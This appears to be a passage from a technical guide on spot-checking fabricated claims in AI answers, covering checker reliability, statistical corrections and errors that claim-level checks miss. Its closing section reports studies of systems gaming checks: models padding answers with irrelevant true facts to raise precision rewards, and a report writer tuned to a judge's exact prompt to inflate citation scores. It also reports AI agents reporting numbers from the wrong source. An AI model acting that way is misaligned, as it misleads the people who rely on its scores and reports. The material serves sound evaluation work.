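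$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b) = \operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of questions needed. The saving is smaller if the two prompts tend to fail on different questions. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, and *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired and grouped comparisons.

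Huang and colleagues compared two automatic checkers using a paired method that also allows for claims from the same report being related. They drew 15 reports at random from their 15 test reports, with repeats allowed, and calculated the difference in the checkers' accuracy on that set. They did this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Their own checker was 14.7 percentage points more accurate than a rival, with an interval from 7.4 to 23.3. A developer comparing two prompts can resample whole questions in the same way.

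Comparing two prompts also gives the developer more chances to choose a favourable result after seeing the labels. One prompt may score better per claim and the other per answer, or the ranking may depend on how inconclusive claims are counted. The developer should therefore write down the questions, extractor, sample size, seed, treatment of inconclusive claims and main measure before anyone checks any claims.

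## How reliable human and automated checkers are

A checker can miss a fabricated claim or flag a supported one, and either mistake changes the rate that a spot-check estimates.

Sensitivity is the share of fabricated claims that a checker flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. Suppose a checker flags the two renewals and the 10-dollar cap in the library answer but passes the Sunday closing. Its sensitivity is 2/3 because it caught two of the three fabricated claims, and its specificity is 1 because it passed the only supported claim. The share of flags that are correct depends on both figures and on how common fabrication is.

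### An audit of a verifier's flags

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited a system that checks and rewrites medical answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). It answered without retrieved passages, so its errors came from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages. The researchers ran this check three times with each of four retrieval set-ups.

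People then examined all 606 claims that the verifier had refuted on its first pass:

| Audit label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination (contradicts the guidelines) | 284 | 46.9% |
| Verifier error (agrees with the guidelines) | 235 | 38.8% |
| Correct according to another source, with no contradiction in the guidelines | 50 | 8.3% |
| Follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

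Of the claims the verifier refuted, 44.7% to 50.6% were actual hallucinations, depending on the retrieval set-up. Counting every refuted claim as an error would therefore have roughly doubled the number of errors detected.

In a check of faithfulness, the share of correct flags would rise to 61%, because the claims in the last two rows would count as fabricated. The guidelines supplied to the verifier do not support them, even if the claims are correct elsewhere.

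The auditors may also have mislabelled some claims as verifier errors. A clinician confirmed the claims they had labelled as true hallucinations, but this check did not cover the 235 they had labelled as verifier errors. A second model also refuted 113 of those 235 claims, so for each of the 113, either both models were wrong or the auditors were.

### Agreement between two verifiers

The second model was GPT-5.4. It rechecked the 606 refuted claims and 300 of the supported ones, using the same passages:

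| | GPT-5.4 refuted | GPT-5.4 did not refute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini refuted | 383 | 223 | 606 |
| GPT-4.1-mini supported | 11 | 289 | 300 |

The two models agreed on 672 of the 906 claims, or 74.2%. Two checkers who labelled claims at random would also agree on some of them, and Cohen's kappa allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

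$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

GPT-4.1-mini refuted 66.9% of these claims and GPT-5.4 refuted 43.5%. If their verdicts were independent, both would refute $0.669 \times 0.435$, or 29.1%, and both would pass $0.331 \times 0.565$, or 18.7%. Expected chance agreement is therefore 47.8%, and kappa is $(0.742 - 0.478)/(1 - 0.478)$, or 0.505. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate".

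The 74.2% agreement depends on the unusual mix of claims in this sample, two thirds of which the verifier had refuted. In the whole study, it refuted 606 claims and accepted 14,274. Reweighting the sample to match those proportions raises agreement to about 95% but barely changes kappa, which is about 0.48. Two checkers can therefore agree on 95% of claims and still disagree on many of the flagged ones.

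Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), three legal analysts judged whether ten citations in legal briefs supported the statements they followed. All three agreed on eight of the ten, yet a version of kappa for several raters was −0.07. These figures imply that 28 of the 30 labels were the same, so chance alone would produce about 88% agreement between pairs of analysts. Publishing the table of counts avoids the problem because readers can see both how often the analysts agreed and how the labels were distributed.

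Agreement between checkers doesn't prove accuracy either. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 refuted 82.4% of the true hallucinations but also 48.1% of the verifier errors. Flagging only the claims that both models refuted would have raised the share of correct flags from 46.9% to 61.1%, but would have missed 50 of the 284 true hallucinations.

### Errors among accepted claims

The audit of refuted claims could not show what the verifier had missed, so the clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. Two of the 89 claims that both models had accepted were wrong (2.2%), as were three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 had disputed (27.3%). Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 300 supported claims gives a miss rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. All five wrong claims were close to correct, such as one that gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats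 per minute instead of 170.

The 3.2% miss rate is the share of accepted claims that were wrong. If that rate holds for all 14,274 accepted claims, the verifier missed about 452 errors and caught 284. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong claims it caught, was therefore only about 39%, while its specificity, the share of correct claims it accepted, was about 98%. The interval for the miss rate is wide, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

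Having an expert review the claims on which two verifier models disagree is an efficient use of the expert's time, because errors were about twelve times as common there. But this would still leave most of the missed errors in place, because disputed claims were rare. About two thirds of the estimated misses were in claims that both models accepted, though this estimate rests on only two observed errors.

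Repeating the check also found more errors. A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The study appears to have generated a new answer for each run, so some of the gain may come from errors that occurred in only some of the answers.

### Errors added by correction

The cardiology system used GPT-5.4 to rewrite refuted claims, up to three times per answer. The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers; 49 of them were real errors and 27 were correct. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%.

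This happens because a wrong refutation leads the rewriting model to try to fix a claim that was already correct. If a verifier wrongly refuted "Loans last 21 days", the model might change the number or weaken the claim to "Loans last a few weeks". Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier wrongly refuted, rewriting made 15 wrong.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. This figure counts only errors the verifier was still refuting and leaves out false claims it accepted. The verifier missed an estimated 452 errors in the answers before correction, nearly one for every four answers, and nothing prompted the system to fix them. The true share of final answers with an error is therefore probably much higher.

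These results favour sending flagged claims to a person over rewriting them automatically. However, the results come from one clinician's judgements in one medical specialty, and the clinician assessed whether accepted claims were correct, not whether the retrieved passages supported them.

### A scorer that saw only part of the evidence

An ordinary programming error can also make a verifier fail. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared a RAG system with a wiki that a model had compiled in advance from the same 24 research papers. GPT-5.4 scored each cited claim against the passages the answer cited for it.

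The scoring program cut the cited text to its first 1,500 characters. RAG passages were about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430. The cut therefore shortened the evidence for nearly all the RAG claims with citations (128 out of 132), but left the evidence for all 241 wiki claims intact. Correcting the error reversed the ranking on supported claims:

| | RAG, cut text | RAG, full text | Wiki, first run | Wiki, rerun |
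|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 18.9% | 53.8% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Unsupported | 34.1% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

(The remaining claims had partial support or contradicted the source.)

A comparison with human labels exposed the fault. Two annotators read the full passages and independently labelled 100 of the claims. They agreed on whether the claim was fully supported in 94 cases, while the original scorer agreed with one annotator in only 54 cases and with the other in only 50. The scorer had marked 14 RAG claims as unsupported that both annotators found fully supported. For 13 of those, some of the claim's key terms appeared in the passages only after the cut.

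Rerunning the scorer could not have revealed this fault. When Cochran repeated the scoring with the cut still in place, only 19 of the 132 RAG verdicts changed and the overall rates stayed close to the originals, because the scorer received the same incomplete evidence each time. A developer could look for such faults by testing the verifier on a claim whose only support is at the end of the longest passage.

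With the full text, the scorer's agreement with the two annotators rose to 69 and 65 claims, and kappa rose from 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.40 and 0.33. Cochran had set a standard in advance of 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40, which the scorer still did not meet with either annotator. In every remaining disagreement, the annotator considered the claim fully supported and the scorer did not. Measured against the first annotator, the corrected scorer therefore had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 60%.

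Neither the RAG claims nor the wiki claims were clearly better supported, according to the annotators' own labels. The annotators found full support for 78% of the RAG claims, and for 78% or 86% of the wiki claims, depending on the annotator. Cochran withdrew the original finding that the wiki's citations were better supported and the proposed explanation for it.

### A stricter prompt for the verifier

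Verma tested whether telling a verifier to be stricter makes it miss fewer errors, using citations from United States court opinions and legal briefs. Some citations were valid, and others had the page number changed to point to a different part of the same case. The verifier received the statement and the text of the cited page.

The basic prompt asked whether the page supported the statement. The stricter prompt told the model to confirm that any quoted words appeared on the page, and not to accept a page merely because it discussed the right topic. It also included an example of a related but wrong page. These are results for five of the fourteen model configurations on court opinions:

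| Model | Wrong pages detected, basic | Wrong pages detected, strict | Valid citations flagged, basic | Valid citations flagged, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

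The detection rate for wrong pages rose in all fourteen configurations, by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points on opinions and 6.5 to 35.5 on briefs. The false alarm rate also rose in every configuration, by 1.0 to 24.7 points across the two sets of documents.

On court opinions, the strict prompt raised the detection rate by more points than the false-alarm rate for every configuration except Gemini 2.5 Flash. But valid citations usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 would catch about 28 of them and flag 110 valid citations. With the strict prompt, it would catch about 34 and flag 161. A reviewer would read 57 more flagged citations to find six or seven more errors. The trade-off is much better with Claude Opus 4.6, where the strict prompt would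 add about seven or eight detected errors and nine or ten false alarms, but the model would still miss nearly half of the wrong pages.

Much of this checking does not need a language model. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. A program that searches the cited page for the quoted words would catch these errors.

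### Correcting the flagged rate

A developer who knows a verifier's sensitivity and specificity can correct the share of claims it flags. Let $\pi$ be the true fabrication rate and $p$ the flagged rate. The verifier flags some fabricated claims and, by mistake, some supported ones:

$$p = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

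Suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the library's claims. The estimated fabrication rate is $(0.08 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.03/0.75$, or 4%. Of 1,000 claims, 40 would be fabricated, and the verifier would flag 32 of them along with 48 of the 960 supported claims. The flagged rate is therefore double the true rate, even though the verifier misses a fifth of the fabrications.

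The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models that grade answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They call an answer positive when the judge marks it correct, so sensitivity and specificity swap roles in their version.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is Youden's $J$. When $J$ is 0, the verifier flags fabricated and supported claims equally often, so its flags carry no information and the formula would divide by zero. When $J$ is small but positive, the formula magnifies any error in the flagged rate, so that at a $J$ of 0.1, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

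The formula can also give a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true rate. If the same verifier flagged only 3% of claims, the estimate would be $-0.02/0.75$, or −2.7%. A verifier with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of claims even when nothing is fabricated. A negative estimate can come from chance or from a specificity figure that is wrong for these claims.

Small errors in specificity matter a great deal when fabrication is rare. In the library example, a specificity of 0.93 would give an estimate of 1.4%, and 0.97 would give 6.5%. A developer has to estimate both rates from claims that people have labelled. If $m_0$ supported claims and $m_1$ fabricated claims have human labels, and the verifier has checked $n$ others, the variance of the estimate is approximately

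$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{\text{sp}(1-\text{sp})}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{\text{se}(1-\text{se})}{m_1}\right],$$

where "se" and "sp" stand for sensitivity and specificity. With 1,000 verified claims and 100 human labels of each kind, the 4% estimate has a margin of about 5.9 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. About 85% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Using 1,000 labelled supported claims instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 2.9 points.

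Checking a random sample by hand may be better than using an automated verifier. If people labelled 200 random claims and found 4% fabricated, the margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points. At that rate, a random sample would need about 2,500 claims to contain 100 fabricated ones, so a developer might have to plant errors to measure a verifier's sensitivity, and these may be easier to spot than real ones.

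The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for the labelled claims as for the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 pairs, then applied them to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation.

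The assumption is especially risky when a developer compares two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong model.

Cochran's figures show how the same thing could happen with citations. The corrected scorer withheld full support from 46.2% of the RAG claims and 58.5% of the wiki claims. Adjusting both rates for the pooled sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 60% gives about 11% for RAG and 31% for the wiki. But the first annotator, whose labels supplied those error rates, withheld full support from 22% of the sampled claims in each system. The scorer was probably stricter with one kind of evidence than with the other,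 so a developer should estimate the error rates separately for each system or prompt.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the fabrication rate in a hand-checked random sample and uses the verifier only to adjust that rate. Suppose people find that 4% of the sample is fabricated, and the verifier flags 7% of the sample but 8% of all claims. PPI++ adds part of the one-percentage-point difference to the 4%, and adds more of it when the verifier's flags correlate more strongly with the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the verifier was poor. It needs a separate hand-checked sample for each system.

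### What people miss

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared trained human judges' and GPT-4o's ratings of whether citations gave full, partial or no support in answers from 45 RAG entries. Judges working from scratch gave the same rating as GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentences.

Another person then rechecked a sample of the disagreements. For this condition, that person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sampled disagreements and with the original judge on 31%. Some of the original judges had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked full support when the passage contained none, perhaps because they relied on what they remembered about the topic.

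When judges saw GPT-4o's rating first, agreement rose to 72%. The topics differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but people may well defer to a label they have already seen. Labels used to measure a verifier should come from people who have not seen its verdicts.

Even experts can misjudge difficult claims. In the *DeepFact* study, Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists knew that their pay depended partly on hidden tests, but they labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have mislabelled between about a quarter and a half of the errors. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from automated verifiers. The task required searching the scientific literature,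 which is much harder than comparing a claim with a leaflet.

Ordinary readers seldom check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to question a chatbot and rate how much they trusted its answers. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions, although valid citations increased it more.

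A verifier's explanation can be as misleading as a citation. In about two thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined, the model wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it did not contain. Reviewers should therefore read the passage before the explanation.

A developer can measure a human checker's sensitivity by adding claims with known errors to the sample, such as "Loans last 23 days", and counting how many the checker flags. The developer can then leave these claims out of the final rate so they don't distort it. Comparing the share flagged at the beginning and end of a long session would also show whether fatigue matters, which these studies did not measure.

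## Errors a claim-by-claim check cannot see

Even if a developer checked every claim without error, some harmful answers would still pass, because the check covers only the claims an answer makes, examines each one separately, and relies on the documents being correct. A less careful checker can also pass a false claim if it looks only for a matching number.

### Omitted facts

Suppose someone asks the library's system how borrowing works, and it replies, "You can keep a book for 21 days." The leaflet supports this, so the answer scores 100% for faithfulness. But it leaves out the fine of 20 cents a day, which the borrower may discover only when returning a book late.

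Omissions can be more common than fabrications. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of clinical notes written by language models. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, doctors who rated 31 summaries noted missing details, such as laboratory tests, more often than plain inaccuracies, but they often praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant parts of the calls. A missing fact is an error only if the reader needed it, so a checker needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain.

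Recall is the share of those facts that the answer includes. Researchers who measure recall usually refer to faithfulness as precision. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list automatically. They retrieve documents about the question, have a language model extract short facts, and merge duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r$) and for how central it is to the topic ($s$). The fact's importance is

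$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each rating. If $F^*$ is the set of facts that rank highest, weighted recall is

$$\text{Rec}_w = \frac{\sum_{f \in F^*} \text{imp}(f)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer covers } f]}{\sum_{f \in F^*} \text{imp}(f)}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5 and some invented ratings, the library's rules might score as follows:

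| Rule | Relevance | Centrality | Importance | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans last 21 days | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Fines are 20 cents a day | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | No |
| One renewal | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | No |

Plain recall is 1/3, or 33%. Weighted recall is 1/2.25, or 44%, because the answer includes the most important rule.

Jafari and colleagues tested six older models and concluded that the models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true for two of their three sets of prompts, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote about eight claims for every fact on the list, and had the highest recall on LongFact (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). A developer who measured only recall would favor such answers.

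A common shortcut replaces the list with a target number of facts, such as the median number of claims that a group of models produce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the group of models could shift the combined score for identical answers by more than 0.1. People can write a more dependable list, but it takes time. For a 2024 test described in *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), assessors read the relevant documents and wrote 10 to 20 questions with answers for each of 19 report requests.

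The list should draw on the whole collection. *CoverageBench* (2026) points out that a model cannot include information that the retriever failed to find. If the list comes only from the retrieved passages, it will have the same gaps as the answer. A completeness score also cannot replace the claim check. The score in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) accepts a number from the wrong fiscal year.

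### True claims that mislead together

Suppose the library's records show that Ana returned a book late, the library suspended her card, and she then complained to the manager. A summary reads, "Ana returned a book late. She complained to the manager. The library suspended her card." Each sentence is true, but the order suggests that the library punished her for complaining.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from such cases. They started with 1,303 pairs of source texts and accurate summaries, taken from television transcripts and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time in the shuffled order. If the summary has $n$ events, the degree of shuffling is

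$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs of events in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

In Ana's case, one of the three pairs is in the wrong order, so the value is 1/3. Zheng and colleagues made four false versions of each summary, with values from 0.80–0.90 (easy to detect) down to 0.05–0.15 (very hard). Human annotators checked a sample of 200 false versions and found that at least 96% at each level had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

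They measured detection with AUC, the probability that a method scores an accurate summary above a false one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Easiest versions | Hardest versions | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (separate facts) | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore (separate sentences) | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini (whole summary) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore (facts and their order) | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

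FActScore did no better than guessing, although it used the same model as the whole-summary check. This is expected, since shuffling leaves the separate facts almost unchanged.

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from lasting facts, such as the number of hearts an octopus has, and checks the order of the events that the source supports. If $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and lasting facts with support, and $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events, then

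$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\,S_E\,(1 - \text{ShuffleD}) + (1-\alpha)\,S_D.$$

The summary about Ana would score 2/3, compared with a perfect score from FActScore. DoveScore scored more than eight points higher than the best existing method that splits a text, but only one point higher than giving GPT-4o-mini the whole summary. Newer models may do much better on this test. It also consists of stories, where order matters more than in a list of library rules. Still, the error occurs in ordinary use. Two of the 31 summaries of doctors' calls listed events in the wrong order.

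An answer can also mislead by combining facts about different things. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) found that models mixed facts about several people with the same name into one biography. FActScore passes such a biography if Wikipedia supports each fact about someone with that name. The paper's alternative, D-FActScore, penalises the mixture.

Leaving out a condition, such as a ban on renewing reserved books, can have a similar effect. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that missing background was the main cause of misleading omissions, and that adding it often corrected the false impression.

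To catch these errors, a checker has to read the whole answer alongside the source and ask what a reader would conclude from the answer. This is quick when the source is a leaflet, but the MontageLie sources average about 4,200 words. It also takes more judgement than checking separate claims, so two checkers may disagree more often.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

Suppose the leaflet sets a 7-day limit for DVDs, and the system tells a borrower that books are due after 7 days. A perfect checker given the full claim would reject it, but a program that searches the leaflet for "7 days" would accept it.

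Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured this kind of error in research papers written by AI agents. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen published studies. The agents' result files were available, so the researchers could look for the origin of each number. Two of them labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
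|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this number for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The number occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the number | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a stratified sample that oversampled numbers their own automatic checker had certified. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 came from the wrong source (89%, or 81% after weighting). The other six, labelled "not found", may not be inventions either, because an agent could have calculated a value without saving it. The weighted results imply that very roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results were unsupported.

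A check that searched the agent's files for each claim's number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, and the match was a log line recording a time of 1.57 seconds. Large result files contain so many numbers that even a wrong number in a paper usually matches something. When the researchers altered numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% still had a match.

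Their checker also compares the words around the number. Let $C$ be the set of words near the number in the paper and $E$ the set of words attached to a matching entry in the files. The score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}},$$

which is higher when the two share more words. The checker repeats this for ten nearby numbers, and certifies the original only if it scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten.

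The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable, so a developer can't treat an uncertified number as an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Using both would reduce the work, but the checker settled only 23% of claims in the held-out test, so a language model or a person would still have to judge most of them.

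RAG systems usually have far fewer numbers to search than these agents did, so the rates may be quite different. The easiest precaution is to keep the item, date, unit and conditions in every extracted claim. For tables and reports, the checker also needs the row and column headings.

### Answers and claims left out of the sample

Some claims never reach the checker. Suppose the library's model writes, "Fines may be capped at 10 dollars." If the extractor skips hedged statements, the invented cap will go unchecked. Extraction can also change from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

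How answers without claims are scored can determine whether a system looks good or bad. In the study, a training method called FAITH led the model to give one-word answers to instructions that called for long ones, and most of these answers yielded no claims. Average precision was 10.1% when such answers counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded. The untrained model scored 61.8%, so FAITH appears much worse or much better depending on a scoring rule that many readers may not notice.

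Abstentions have a similar effect. Another method, FLAME, raised the accuracy of attempted answers on a set of short questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model attempted fewer questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

A system can therefore improve its fabrication rate by saying less. Suppose the library tests two prompts on the same 100 questions:

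| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90 | 50 |
| Claims | 360 | 100 |
| Fabricated claims | 18 | 2 |
| Share of claims fabricated | 5% | 2% |
| Supported claims per question asked | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Prompt B has the lower fabrication rate, but gives borrowers less than a third as much supported information. Abstaining on the other 50 questions is correct if the leaflet does not answer them, but makes prompt B much less useful if the leaflet answers 40 of them. Prompt B's fabrication rate is 2% in both cases.

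Checking only prominent claims can also miss problems in the rest of a paper. In the benchmark of AI-written papers, the official judge had only about 2.4 criteria per submission for tracing numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 and another agent, sol-5.6, both received integrity scores of about 92 or 93 out of 100, yet the automatic checker certified 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers and 63% of those in sol-5.6's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly while many of its other numbers were harder to trace, but they don't have enough human labels to confirm this.

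A developer can publish the number of claims and the abstention rate with almost no extra work. Drawing separate samples of abstentions and of sentences that yielded no claims takes more. Someone has to read all the retrieved passages to decide whether an abstention was correct, and search the rest of the collection to learn whether the retriever missed the answer.

### Errors in the documents

A perfect checker also passes claims that repeat an error in a document, such as the 12-day misprint, so somebody has to check the documents. At the library, a staff member can compare the leaflet with the current rules whenever the rules change, and one correction fixes every later answer about that rule. In a large collection, each document needs an owner and a review date. The amount of work depends on how many documents there are and how often they change, not on how many questions users ask.

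For documents from the web, there may be no owner to ask. A developer can compare claims with a second source, but a claim missing from that source isn't necessarily wrong. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against passages from Wikipedia articles, the passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. A contradiction between sources is a more useful warning, but a person must still find out which source is right.

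### Tuning to the check

Once a team revises its system to do well on a particular check, a better score may reflect what the check leaves out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write factual answers. They tried rewards for precision, for the number of supported claims (detail), and for answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's (relevance). GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original's:

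| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding both precision and detail gave the best scores on those two measures but the least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A claim-by-claim check would give this answer a high score. Adding a reward for relevance removed most of the incentive to pad answers, with little loss of precision.

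Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the large gain in precision, but they used only a tenth of the original training steps. They also found that supported but irrelevant claims were common in long answers from all the methods. Excluding these claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35.1% to 28.3%, so training was not the only cause of padding.

These experiments changed the model's weights, but Dietz and colleagues showed that a system can also exploit a check without training. Their system, Crucible, writes reports with citations. They gave it the exact prompt that an automatic judge used to test whether a citation supported a sentence, and had it discard every sentence that failed. In a 2025 evaluation with that judge, its citation support score rose from 0.83 to 0.99. In another part of the same evaluation campaign, where people judged the citations, the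 team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the automatic score was inflated.

The filter may also have made real improvements, since one of the researchers considered the filtered citations more faithful in a report they examined. But when Crucible also received the judge's list of required facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure, and the team could not agree on whether its report contained more relevant facts than the ordinary version. Adding recall to a spot-check therefore does not prevent this problem if the team can see the judge's list.

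A team can overfit to a check without copying its prompt. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true fabrication rate of 5%, and checks 200 independent claims from each. By chance, the lowest of the 20 fabrication counts will average about 4.7, or 2.4% of the claims. The developer would choose that prompt and report that fabrication had halved, although all 20 prompts were equally good.

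The remedy is to test the chosen prompt once on questions that nobody used during tuning, preferably with a different verifier or with human checkers. This requires a second sample as large as the original. If the team revises the prompt again after seeing the result, those questions have become part of the tuning, and the next test needs another new sample of the same size.
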